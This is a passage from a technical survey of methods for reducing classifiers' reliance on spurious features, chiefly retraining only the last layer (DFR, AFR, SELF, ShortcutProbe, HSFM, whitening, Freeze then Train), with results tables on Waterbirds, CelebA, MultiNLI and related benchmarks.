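| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, too few to learn good bird features from scratch, so most of its extractor's quality comes from ImageNet pretraining. CelebA has 34 times as many, and its extractor does almost as well without pretraining. The exact settings of the ERM run matter much less. One Waterbirds model trained with a stronger weight penalty had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1%, and training a new head raised it to 88.0%.

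Pretraining could explain the Waterbirds results, so small networks trained from random weights provide stronger evidence that ERM itself learns core features. On a version of Colored MNIST with five classes and a 95% correlation between color and class, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% that ERM reached when color and class were unrelated. With a 99.5% correlation, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80.4%.

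Kirichenko and colleagues also used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognize in the bottom half, such as a 7 or 9, or a car or truck. The bottom half determined the label. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the top digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new head still distinguished 7s from 9s with about 99% accuracy, but did much worse on cars and trucks.

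However, a good score from a new head doesn't prove that the extractor learned the core feature. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained extractors only on the digits 0 and 1, then fitted heads to the complete images. These heads reached 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks. At a perfect correlation, the extractors from the main experiment clearly beat this control only on the 7s and 9s. For coats and dresses, generic features for recognizing shapes were enough to explain the result. At correlations of 99% and 95%, the main extractors did better than the control on all three datasets.

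### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet models

The designers of benchmarks such as Waterbirds added or selected the spurious feature on purpose. To test DFR on spurious features that a model learns from ordinary photographs, Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted new heads for nine broad object classes. A head fitted to unaltered photographs classified 92% of objects correctly on a black background, but only 86% on a random background from another photograph.

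Fitting the head to images with random backgrounds reduced its reliance on the background but did not eliminate it. When the background of each test image was replaced with seven alternatives, the prediction stayed the same 92.4% of the time, up from 87.5%. On images whose object and background came from different classes, the share of predictions that matched the background fell from 14.8% to 11.2%. Adding unaltered photographs to the head's training data kept most of this improvement and almost all of the accuracy on ordinary images.

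The other test concerned texture. ImageNet models tend to classify an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, while people usually answer "cat". Shape bias is the share of such images that a model classifies by shape. To change this bias, Kirichenko and colleagues trained classifier heads on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with the textures replaced by style transfer.

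| Model | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Same extractor, head fitted to stylized images | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Same extractor, head fitted to both kinds | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network trained on stylized images | 81.4% | 60.3% |

Refitting the head took minutes on a single GPU once the features had been saved, and it raised shape bias by 12.6 points. Training the whole network on the same stylized images raised it by 60 points. The new head achieved only about a fifth of that gain, so in this case the extractor limits what DFR can do. On Waterbirds, by contrast, a new head was enough to match group DRO.

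### Extractors from group-robust training

If group DRO works by teaching the extractor better features, its extractor should still perform better than the others after DFR retrains every model's head. Izmailov and colleagues tested this on six datasets. Besides the four above, they used satellite images, where the task is to identify the type of land use in different regions of the world, and chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung. Most of the X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show a chest drain, which is a treatment for it.

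They trained extractors with ERM, group DRO and two simpler methods that weight the loss by the size of each group or class. Then they fitted a new head to each extractor on group-balanced validation data. On Waterbirds, the new head raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's fell slightly, from 90.6% to 90.0%. On all six datasets, none of the robust methods kept an advantage of more than one or two points over ERM, even though group DRO's settings were tuned for worst-group accuracy and ERM used default settings.

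DFR hardly improved the best group DRO models, which supports the same conclusion because it means their heads were already close to the best possible for their features. The exception was the satellite images, whose training set predates 2016, unlike the validation and test sets, so a new head also adapts to more recent pictures.

Group DRO therefore gained most of its advantage by weighting features better, and it needed group labels for the whole training set and several full training runs to do so. Early stopping worked in much the same way. Group DRO models that had deteriorated late in training recovered with a new head, so the core feature was still in the extractor and only its weight in the head had fallen. These results don't measure how much of the spurious feature remains in an extractor, because the new head is scored on predicting the label.

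The choice of network made a much bigger difference than the training method. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of the satellite image and X-ray datasets. After DFR, worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with the model's average accuracy on every dataset except the X-rays, where DFR rarely improved on the original head. Before DFR this relationship was much weaker, and many Waterbirds models with quite different average accuracies had a worst-group accuracy of around 20%.

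The best results came from ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. It reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA with only ERM and a new head. Earlier work had suggested that vision transformers are more robust to spurious correlations than convolutional networks, but Izmailov and colleagues found no consistent difference between them at the same average accuracy. For a ResNet-50, pretraining with labels worked best, and pretraining without labels came close.

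Strong regularization, which group DRO needs, did little to improve the features. On CelebA, the ERM model trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings with its original head, but the highest after DFR. One form of data augmentation, erasing random blocks of the image, even lowered worst-group accuracy after DFR on Waterbirds, perhaps because a block is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background.

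### Whether the benchmarks flatter DFR

Izmailov and colleagues warn against relying on Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 that had never been trained on it reached 88.2% with a new head, and fine-tuning on Waterbirds added less than five points. For a ConvNeXt pretrained on the larger ImageNet, fine-tuning raised the result from 94.0% to 94.3%. Many of the Waterbirds species are classes in the larger ImageNet, so the extractor had learned to recognize the birds before it was fine-tuned on data with the spurious correlation. A high score on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence about what ERM learns from biased data.

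The validation set also helps. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) lists the group counts for each split. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land and 133 on water, so the background is already balanced within each kind of bird. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so DFR with validation data has access to more minority examples than any method that trains only on the training set. CelebA is a harder test in this respect because blond men make up about 1% of both splits, but its validation set is large enough to include 182 of them.

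Kirichenko and colleagues respond that nearly every competing method also needs group labels on the validation set to tune its settings, and that anyone who has such labels should train on them too. The fairest comparison is then with Spread Spurious Attribute, which also trains on the labelled validation data, using it to guess the groups in the training set. It scored 89.0% on Waterbirds, 89.8% on CelebA, 76.6% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments. DFR did better on Waterbirds and CivilComments and worse on the other two, so the two methods perform about equally well when given the same information, though DFR takes far less compute to run.

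This answer doesn't help someone with few minority examples to label. Suppose a hospital has 200 validation images in two equal classes, and the spurious feature matches the label in 95% of them. Each minority group then has five images, and the balanced set has 20. After setting half of it aside to choose the penalty, two or three images per group are left for measuring worst-group accuracy. With three images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

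Delzer and Bender compared DFR and group DRO with three corrections that draw on methods for explaining a model's decisions. They made both the training and validation data scarce, with a very strong spurious correlation in each. Two of the corrections use labelled examples to estimate the direction of the spurious feature inside the network. One then projects that direction out, and the other penalizes the model for being sensitive to it.

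The third, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), uses an image generator to change a training image just enough to flip the model's prediction. A teacher, either a human expert or an unbiased model, then judges whether the true class has changed. If the generator has altered only the spurious feature, say by moving a waterbird onto land, CFKD adds the new image to the training set with its original label. Each round adds examples to the minority groups.

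The explanation-based methods generally did better than DFR and group DRO, and CFKD improved generalization most consistently. Delzer and Bender also found that the shortage of minority examples made it unreliable to choose settings on the validation set, which directly affects DFR's penalty. CFKD can also create examples for a minority group that has none, while DFR needs existing examples to balance the data.

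CFKD doesn't need group labels, but its teacher supplies a correct judgement on every altered image, which the other methods don't receive. Its lead over DFR may partly reflect this extra supervision. Like DFR, the other two explanation-based methods need labels that mark the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender therefore reran every method that depends on such labels, using labels from an automatic tool that clusters heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. The tool had difficulty with complex features and very small groups, the cases where DFR most needs help.

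### Generating the balanced set

Luo and colleagues try to supply the missing balanced data with an image generator. Their method, SAGE, first sorts the training images of each class into clusters of similar images, using features from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. They then fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce images for any given class and cluster, and merge clusters that it treats as nearly the same. The generator produces equally many images for each merged cluster, and DFR fits a head to the result. No one has to label a background or a gender. (Other methods avoid group labels without generating images, for instance by giving more weight to held-out examples with a high loss.)

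Luo and colleagues tested the generated sets by fitting heads to the same ERM extractors with either real or synthetic balanced data. MetaShift is a small dataset of cats and dogs in which the objects around the animals predict the species during training but not at test time. The last column gives the range across three synthetic set sizes.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR, real set | DFR, synthetic set |
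|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73.2% | 89.7% | 84.1–88.6% |
| CelebA | 44.6% | 62.8% | 79.5–82.6% |
| MetaShift | 64.2% | 69.5% | 62.6–73.4% |

In the CelebA row, synthetic images score almost 20 points higher than real ones, but the real-image result is unusually low. Kirichenko and colleagues reported 88.3% for DFR on real CelebA data, higher than any of the synthetic results. Luo and colleagues attribute part of the gap to their use of a single random draw and no ℓ1 penalty. In the original experiments, however, omitting either the repeated draws or the penalty lowered the result by only two or three points, so most of the 25-point difference between the two real-data results remains unexplained. The safer conclusion is that synthetic data recovers much of DFR's benefit when no group labels exist.

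Luo and colleagues also added generated images of rare clusters to the extractor's training set. Without a new head, this raised worst-group accuracy by only four to six points on each dataset. With both the generated images and a new head, SAGE reached 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift, the best results in their comparison among methods that use no group labels.

The size of the synthetic set is a weak point. On MetaShift, the smallest set left the model slightly worse than ERM and the largest improved it by nine points. A user without group labels can't measure worst-group accuracy, and so has no direct way to choose the size.

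SAGE also depends on its clusters matching the spurious feature. Luo and colleagues checked this afterwards with the true labels by measuring the share of images that have their cluster's most common spurious value. The share was 98.2% on CelebA and 93.7% on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds figure is less impressive than it looks, because putting each kind of bird into one cluster would already give 86.0%, according to their group counts. The same calculation gives 58.0% on CelebA, so the clusters there do separate men from women. On MetaShift the share was only 72.5%, yet SAGE still improved on ERM by 15 points, which suggests that balancing clusters can help even when they don't match the groups closely.

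## Retraining the classifier head without group labels

DFR uses group labels to balance the examples on which it fits the head and to choose its penalty by worst-group accuracy. All the methods below fit the head without group labels, but several still need them for tuning. Some use an ERM model's mistakes to help find minority examples, because the model gets minority groups wrong much more often than majority groups.

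### Weighting examples by the first model's errors

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, turn these mistakes into weights. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) has four steps:

1. Split the training set at random into parts of 80% and 20%.
2. Train the whole network by ERM on the larger part.
3. For each example i in the smaller part, record p̂_i, the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and compute the weight μ_i ∝ exp(−γ·p̂_i)/n_i, where n_i is the number of examples in its class.
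4. Refit the head on the smaller part by minimizing Σ μ_i·ℓ_i + λ‖W − W₀‖², where W₀ is the old head.

The constant γ sets how much extra weight misclassified examples get. At γ = 0, the weights only balance the classes. The penalty λ keeps the new head close to the old one, which limits overfitting and the loss of accuracy on the majority groups.

AFR needs the split because the network fits its training examples almost perfectly. On those examples p̂ is close to 1 in every group, so the weights would hardly differ. Just Train Twice, an older method, also gives more weight to misclassified examples but identifies them in the training set. It therefore has to stop training the first model early and then train a second network from scratch, whereas AFR's second stage often takes less than a minute.

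In the two-feature example, suppose the first model predicts from the background alone with 95% confidence. Then p̂ is 0.95 on majority examples and 0.05 on minority examples, so each minority example gets e^(0.9γ) times the weight of a majority example. There are 19 majority examples for each minority one, so the two groups have equal total weight when e^(0.9γ) = 19, or γ ≈ 3.3. The new head then ignores the background, as in DFR. But at γ = 4.4, the minority group would have 73% of the total weight, and the new head would learn the reverse correlation.

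The best γ thus depends on how badly the first model does. On Waterbirds, where the real network also relies partly on the bird, γ = 4.4 gave the two minority groups 46% of the weight, although they make up 5% of the data. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues choose γ and λ on a validation set with group labels, though they report that AFR often works without careful tuning.

In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) ran AFR without any group labels, choosing its settings by accuracy on the worst class. AFR raised worst-group accuracy from 80.3% to 88.7% on Waterbirds and from 45.6% to 77.8% on CelebA, but on MultiNLI it scored 66.6%, slightly below ERM. Worst-class accuracy may be a poor guide to settings on MultiNLI, because only 2% of the entailment pairs in the validation set contain a negation word.

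### Balancing the classes and selecting disagreements

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tried the simpler method of fitting the head to held-out data and balancing only the classes. Averaged over four datasets, this reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% without class balancing.

The table compares this method with the paper's own version of DFR and with selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), described below. All three use half of the validation set to fit the head. The last column, calculated from the validation counts, gives the smallest group's share of the data after the classes are balanced.

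| Dataset | Class-balanced ERM | Class-balanced head | SELF | DFR | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.9% | 92.6% | 93.0% | 92.4% | 25% |
| CivilComments | 61.4% | 80.4% | 79.1% | 81.8% | 19% |
| CelebA | 67.2% | 73.7% | 83.9% | 87.0% | 3% |
| MultiNLI | 69.2% | 64.7% | 70.7% | 70.8% | 0.7% |

The last column explains much of the pattern. In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups, and the method is effectively DFR. The same is nearly true of CivilComments. On CelebA, class balancing still leaves blond men at 3% of the data, and the head scores 13 points below DFR. The MultiNLI classes were already balanced, so class balancing changes nothing, and the retrained head does worse than ERM.

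SELF selects a small set of held-out examples and finetunes the existing head on them. Its best version compares the predictions of the final ERM model with those of a copy saved earlier in training, and selects examples on which the two disagree. LaBonte and colleagues present experiments and theory suggesting that the worst group is overrepresented among these examples. Only the selected examples need class labels. They make up less than 3% of the held-out set, and sometimes there are as few as 20. Other methods look for minority examples with committees of deliberately biased classifiers.

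Selecting examples by disagreement doesn't require knowing which of the two models is wrong. This helps on CivilComments, where the early model does better than the final one on the worst group, so a method that relied on the early model's mistakes would pick the wrong examples. SELF needs a validation set with group labels to choose its settings, though LaBonte and colleagues report that 1% of those labels is enough.

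LaBonte and colleagues also described a "free lunch", in which they split the training set at random into two parts, trained the network on one, and fitted a class-balanced head to the other. This beat class-balanced ERM on the full training set by up to 17 points of worst-group accuracy and needed no extra data or labels, even for tuning. Both parts had the same group imbalance, and they could not explain the gain.

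### Why retraining seemed to work on unbalanced data

LaBonte and Muthukumar returned to the question two years later, with new collaborators, in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill et al., 2025). They tested two explanations on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, and found support only for the second.

The first explanation begins with neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point late in training. If the training features collapsed onto class means dominated by the majority groups, the ERM head would be biased. Held-out features don't collapse, so a new head trained on them would still have varied examples to learn from. Gradient descent would then move this head towards the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. Earlier theory had shown that, under certain conditions, this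 classifier has the best worst-group accuracy.

Hill and colleagues measured collapse with the quantity

NC₁ = (1/K)·tr(Σ_A Σ_R†)

where K is the number of classes, Σ_A is the covariance of the features within classes, Σ_R is the covariance of the class means, and † marks the pseudo-inverse. It approaches zero as the features collapse. In their experiments NC₁ fell during the first few epochs and then levelled off well above zero, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on training and held-out data stayed within a factor of ten of each other.

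The margins didn't fit the maximum-margin explanation either. After ten times the usual number of steps, the new head was still some distance from the maximum-margin classifier. A group's smallest margin on the held-out set was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. The calculation left out misclassified examples, so it is a rough test, but the slow convergence alone makes the explanation doubtful.

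The second explanation is that retraining helps when the held-out data are more group-balanced than the training data. To test this, Hill and colleagues removed examples until the minority groups were 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the size of the majority groups. They varied this ratio separately in the training and held-out sets while keeping the size of each set fixed. For a fair comparison, they trained the ERM baseline on both sets together.

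Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set had the higher ratio, and it hurt performance when the held-out set had the lower one. The worst-group accuracies of the retrained and ERM models were also correlated across the five ratios, with average coefficients of 0.93 on Waterbirds, above 0.99 on CivilComments, about 0.75 on CelebA and about 0.80 on MultiNLI. Each underlying coefficient was computed from five points, and one of the CelebA coefficients was 0.35. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy dropped as the groups approached equal size, so equal groups are not always the best target.

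Hill and colleagues then returned to the original group proportions by taking the held-out Waterbirds images from the training set instead of the more balanced validation set. Without class balancing, the retrained head did not beat ERM by more than one standard deviation on any of the four datasets. The two-feature example is consistent with this result, since held-out data with the same majority share push a new head towards the same shortcut.

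Much of the improvement that LaBonte and colleagues reported from retraining the head came from a weak baseline. They had balanced the classes by drawing examples from the smaller class more often. When a whole network trains this way on CelebA or CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy falls. A head trained on frozen features doesn't have this problem, so retraining recovers the accuracy of the best class-balanced ERM model. This is useful when one doesn't know in advance which balancing method will work. Hill and colleagues found three combinations of balancing methods that beat every ERM model by at least one standard deviation, but they compared 64 combinations with three runs each, so a few such results could be chance.

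AFR also fits this account, since its weights make the held-out set effectively more balanced. Hill and colleagues conclude that DFR probably sets an upper limit for head retraining without group labels. This limit might not apply to the remaining methods, because they change the features or the loss as well as the balance of the data.

### Penalizing features that classes share

ShortcutProbe looks for features that lead the head to give the same prediction for examples of different classes. If a network labels both a waterbird on water and a landbird on water as waterbirds, the features the two images share are a likely shortcut.

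The method represents shortcuts as a small subspace of the feature space, spanned by the K columns of a matrix A. For a feature vector v, the shortcut part is the projection

Pv, with P = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

Zheng and colleagues first keep the head fixed and train A on examples that the model assigns to each class, rightly or wrongly. They choose A so that the head makes the same predictions from Pv alone, with a penalty η‖Pv − v‖² that keeps the projection close to the original features. They then fix A and refit the head by minimizing the ratio

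L_ori / L_spu

where L_ori is the ordinary loss on the full features and L_spu is the loss when the head receives only Pv. The new head should therefore predict the label well from all the features and badly from the shortcut part.

This definition doesn't guarantee that the subspace contains only spurious features. With two classes, projecting v onto the difference between the head's two rows leaves every prediction unchanged, whatever mixture of bird and background features the head uses. The refitting step would then push the new head away from the old head as a whole. This is consistent with an ablation on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, in which even a random, untrained A improved worst-group accuracy, though a trained one did better.

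Zheng and colleagues take the examples from half of the validation set. They sort these by loss within each class, split each class into a high-loss and a low-loss group, and keep the most confident predictions from each. They tune on the other half of the validation set using worst-class accuracy, so the method needs no group labels at any stage. None of the methods in the table below use group labels, and "class-label DFR" balances classes instead of groups. The spurious features in CheXpert are the patient's race and gender.

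| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.3% | 45.6% | 22.0% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Class-label DFR | 90.3% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 72.6% | 76.6% |
| AFR | 88.7% | 77.8% | 72.4% | 66.6% | 74.6% |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8% | 83.4% | 75.0% | 74.3% | 79.9% |

ShortcutProbe scores highest in every column, but its lead on Waterbirds is smaller than the variation between runs. Its clearest gain is on CelebA, where it beats class-label DFR by 11 points but still falls short of the 87% to 89% that DFR reaches with group labels. The MultiNLI results are harder to interpret. Class-label DFR gains almost six points over ERM, while LaBonte and colleagues found that a class-balanced head lost more than four, so the details of fitting and tuning evidently matter a lot on this dataset.

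### Editing features to fix hard examples

*HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) keeps the extractor frozen but edits the saved features of some training examples. Its method, hard-set-guided feature-space meta-learning, looks for edits that make a head trained on the edited features do better on difficult validation examples.

It starts with a class-balanced sample of training images and their features H. In each round it collects a hard set, made up of the validation examples with the highest loss in each class. The optimization then has two levels. An inner loop trains the head for T steps on H, giving new weights W′(H). An outer loop measures the loss of this head on the hard set and changes the features to reduce it:

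H ← H − η·∇_H L_hard(W′(H))

Computing this gradient requires differentiating through the inner loop's T training steps. After several such edits, the method trains the actual head on the edited features and selects a new hard set.

In the simplest case, the head takes one inner step from zero weights. In the two-feature example, its new weights are then proportional to the average of y·h over the sample, where h is an example's feature vector. This average starts at (1, 1.8). If the hard set contains only minority examples, the outer gradient moves every y·h in the direction (1, −2). Once they have moved by 0.9 times this vector, the average is (1.9, 0), and the head ignores the background. Moving them further would reverse the shortcut, but the majority examples would then have the higher loss and enter the next hard set.

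To see what the edits do to real features, Yazdan Parast and colleagues applied the method to CLIP features and used an image generator to turn the edited features into pictures. In the examples they show, the edits moved waterbirds from water to land and landbirds from land to water. The method had in effect created minority examples without background labels.

The table gives worst-group accuracy with a ResNet-50. Each Dominoes image combines a car or truck, which determines the label, with a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious feature.

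| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.6% | 30.6% | 64.1% | 78.6% |
| DFR with group labels | 92.3% | 88.3% | 72.8% | 90.0% |
| HSFM | 93.1% | 89.2% | 77.2% | 90.4% |

CelebA is the most informative of these tests. The Waterbirds and Dominoes validation sets are balanced within each class, so a head that only balanced the classes should also do well on them. In the CelebA validation set, only 6% of the blond people are men, and HSFM still matches DFR without using group labels to fit the head. MetaShift has only 81 validation images, which helps to explain DFR's low score. Those images also show the animals by shelves, as the test images do and the training images don't, so the hard set exposes HSFM to the test conditions in advance.

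HSFM and DFR are less than a point apart on the three larger datasets, so these results hardly challenge the limit that Hill and colleagues proposed. HSFM still uses group labels for tuning, and it has more settings to tune than DFR. Yazdan Parast and colleagues list seven, most of which differ between datasets. The size of the training sample, for instance, ranges from 16 to 1,024 images per class. They don't report how well HSFM works when a user chooses these settings without group labels.

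### Whitening the features first

Whitening subtracts the mean from the features and multiplies the result by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the features' covariance matrix. The whitened features are uncorrelated and have variance 1 in every direction. Whitening uses neither group labels nor the first model's errors.

The usual ℓ2 penalty on the head's weights favours large features. In the two-feature example, the background feature is twice as large as the bird feature, so it can change the score by one unit with half the weight and a quarter of the penalty. Holstege and colleagues show that the same preference holds in general for directions with high variance, and that whitening removes it. An ordinary penalty is enough to produce this preference, so their argument doesn't require the head to reach the maximum-margin solution, which Hill and colleagues found happens very slowly.

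With equal classes, the features in the example have the covariance matrix

Σ = [[1, 1.8], [1.8, 4]]

and the average of y·x is (1, 1.8). One gradient step from zero on the whitened features, translated back to the original ones, gives

w = ½·Σ⁻¹·(1, 1.8) = (1/1.52)·(4 − 3.24, −1.8 + 1.8) = (0.5, 0)

Without whitening, the step gave (0.5, 0.9). Later steps also leave the background's weight at zero, since every example has the same margin. The result is exact because the bird feature equals the label, which makes (1, 1.8) the first column of Σ.

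Noise in the bird feature breaks this equality. If the noise has variance σ², the top-left entry of Σ becomes 1 + σ² and the weights become proportional to (0.76, 1.8σ²), so the background gets a positive weight again. If only the background feature were noisy, its weight would stay at zero.

Holstege and colleagues proved a related result for maximum-margin classifiers in a model with many additional noise features. If the core feature is noise-free and there are fewer features than examples, the whitened classifier uses only the core feature. If there are more features than examples, and the noise in the core and spurious features is proportional to their size, some spurious weight remains. With the correlation from Waterbirds, their formula puts the background's contribution to the score, relative to the bird's, at

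0.9σ²/(0.19 + σ²)

This ratio doesn't depend on the background's size. It is 0.31 at σ² = 0.1 and never exceeds 0.9, so the average minority example is still classified correctly. But if both features have noise of the same absolute variance, the larger background also has a higher signal-to-noise ratio, and whitening can't remove that advantage. The weights are then in the same proportion as in the squared-loss solution discussed earlier, which misclassifies the average minority example once the noise is large enough.

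On real data, Holstege and colleagues balanced the classes when fitting the head and chose the penalty by class-balanced accuracy, so they used no group labels. Whitening the features raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points over the untreated features, with a significant gain on CelebA as well. Rescaling each feature to variance 1, as DFR does, cannot replace whitening because it leaves the correlations between features in place, and it scored 23.6 points below whitening on Waterbirds.

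Whitening greatly enlarges directions with almost no variance, which may contain only noise. This problem is worst when there are about as many features as examples. Holstege and colleagues therefore adjust the estimated variances before whitening, although this made no significant difference on the three benchmarks.

Whitening also improved DFR and AFR on Waterbirds. The validation set for these experiments kept the training set's correlation and had only 13 waterbirds on land, instead of the usual 133. Each of DFR's balanced samples therefore had at most 52 images, so the penalty had a large influence on the result.

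On MultiNLI, whitening made no significant difference to the ordinary head, DFR or AFR. It lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.8 points for NeuronTune, a method that deletes features with unusually high values on misclassified examples. Whitening did shift the MultiNLI head towards lower-variance directions, as it did on the image datasets, so it probably failed to help because negation words don't correspond to a high-variance direction.

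Whitening can increase the head's reliance on the spurious feature if that feature is small. Suppose the background in the two-feature example were half the size of the bird instead of twice its size. After one gradient step on the untreated features, the background would contribute 0.5² × 0.9 = 0.225 times as much to the score as the bird. After whitening, with proportional noise of σ² = 0.1, it would contribute 0.31 times as much.

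## When the extractor has not learned the core feature

Retraining the head works only if the frozen features distinguish the classes within each background. Suppose image x shows a waterbird on land, image x′ shows a landbird on land, and the extractor gives both the same feature vector, so φ(x) = φ(x′). Then W·φ(x) = W·φ(x′) for every W, so every linear head makes the same prediction for both images. A nonlinear head does too, because its only input is φ(x).

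If the features contain only the background and some variation unrelated to the bird, a head can classify birds on land correctly only by chance. Its accuracies on waterbirds on land and landbirds on land will add up to 100%, so its worst-group accuracy can't exceed 50%. Extractors rarely lose the core feature this completely. More often, theLearned features still contain it weakly, mixed with other things, and a head that gives it more weight also gives more weight to whatever it is mixed with.

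### Noise in the core feature

Kirichenko and colleagues found that ERM usually learns core features well enough for a new head to use. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, worked out when this should fail. It depends on what they call non-realizable noise, the part of the label that a feature can't account for however well the network learns it. This noise includes mislabelled and ambiguous examples for the core feature, and consists of the exceptions to the correlation for the spurious feature. If radiologists mislabel 10% of a hospital's X-rays while the hospital's marker matches the recorded label in 95% of them, the marker predicts the recorded labels better than the lungs do.

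In Ye and colleagues' model, the label is the core signal c plus noise with variance η_c². During training, the spurious feature s is the label plus noise with variance η_s². At test time, s is only noise. The linear predictor with the lowest training loss is

αc + (1 − α)s, with α = η_s²/(η_c² + η_s²)

so the noisier feature gets less weight. A two-layer linear network with a single hidden unit learns this mixture as its only feature, and a new head can only rescale it.

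Suppose c has variance 1, the core noise has variance 0.1 and the spurious noise has variance 0.4. Then α = 0.8, and at test time the learned feature is 0.8c plus noise with variance 0.2² × 0.4 = 0.016. The best new head has a squared error 24% above the unavoidable minimum. If we swap the two noise levels, α falls to 0.2, and the feature is 0.2c plus noise with variance 0.8² × 0.1 = 0.064, which exceeds the signal's variance of 0.04. The best new head's squared error is then 2.5 times the minimum.

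Ye and colleagues also proved bounds for wider networks, assuming unlimited data and very small training steps. When the core noise η_c is below the spurious noise η_s, the error after retraining the head approaches a limit of at most 1 + η_c²/η_s² times the minimum. When the core noise is much larger, the error stays far above the minimum however long the extractor trains. Waterbirds is a favourable case because it has 0% core noise and 5% spurious noise.

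### Freeze then Train

A training method that relies on the labels has no way of knowing that a feature which predicts them poorly will matter later. Freeze then Train (FTT) therefore sets aside some features that it selects without labels:

1. Start from a pretrained extractor with m features and compute its features on the training images. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the p·m directions in which they vary most, and freeze this part.
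2. Make a second copy of the pretrained extractor with (1 − p)·m outputs. Attach a head to both sets of features, and train the copy and the head by ERM while the first part stays frozen.

A user then refits the head on balanced data, as in DFR. Ye and colleagues proved that this reaches the minimum error in their linear model at almost any noise level. The proof assumes that the core feature lies along the directions of greatest variance and that the frozen part is large enough to capture them all. FTT could still miss a core feature with little variance. It also doubles the size of the network but hardly changes the number of trainable weights.

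To test the noise condition, Ye and colleagues flipped some of the Waterbirds labels while keeping the background's agreement with the recorded label at 95%. They flipped labels in both the training data and the data used to retrain the head, but tested on correct labels. The table shows accuracy after retraining the head. With unreliable labels they could not form the usual four groups, so "worst group" here means the worse of the two backgrounds, and the figures are higher than those in earlier sections. "Pretrained only" is the case p = 1, which keeps only PCA features from ImageNet pretraining. FTT uses p = 0.25.

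| Core noise | ERM | Pretrained only | FTT | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 94.5% | 93.3% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 92.9% | 85.3% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 93.0% | 92.8% | 86.8% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 93.1% | 92.4% | 78.6% |

On Waterbirds, ERM improves the pretrained features when the labels are clean but damages them at 6% core noise, just above the background's 5% noise. On CelebA, Ye and colleagues removed examples to bring the spurious noise down to 6%. The benefit of ERM also shrank, from 2.5 points with clean labels to 0.5 at 10% core noise, but ERM never made the features worse. The condition therefore predicts the trend better than it predicts the exact noise level at which ERM becomes harmful.

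Just Train Twice does badly because many of the misclassified examples it upweights are now mislabelled. AFR's weights would presumably cause the same problem.

On Waterbirds, FTT scored 4.8 points higher than ERM at the highest noise level, but so did the ImageNet features without fine-tuning. Averaged over six noise levels, the pretrained features scored 92.9% and FTT 93.1%, or 93.6% with p = 0.5. So on this dataset FTT mainly preserves features already learned in pretraining. FTT beat ERM by an average of 4.1 points across 25 combinations of noise levels on Dominoes, but by only 0.3 points on CelebA.

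### Reading features from earlier layers

An extractor may compute the core feature in an early layer and lose part of it before the last layer. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, therefore fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of a frozen network. They used a validation set to choose the best layer and discarded the layers above it.

They fitted the classifiers either to data from the test distribution or to the original training set, with its spurious correlation intact. On the training set, fitting a new classifier to an earlier layer's features instead of the last layer's raised worst-group accuracy from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds, from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA, and from 20.8% to 46.0% on MultiCelebA, a version of CelebA with more than one spurious feature. This approach needs no minority examples beyond those in the training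 set, but choosing the layer by worst-group accuracy still requires group labels on the validation set.

With the whole validation set available for fitting, the advantage on Waterbirds disappeared. The second-to-last layer of features reached 94.0% and the last reached 93.9%, so the last layer had not lost the information about the birds. The difference between the two experiments probably comes from the memorization that also weakens DFR on training data. Uselis and Oh measured the resulting shift in the features for each group and layer as

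|1 − D(train, test)/D(train, train)|

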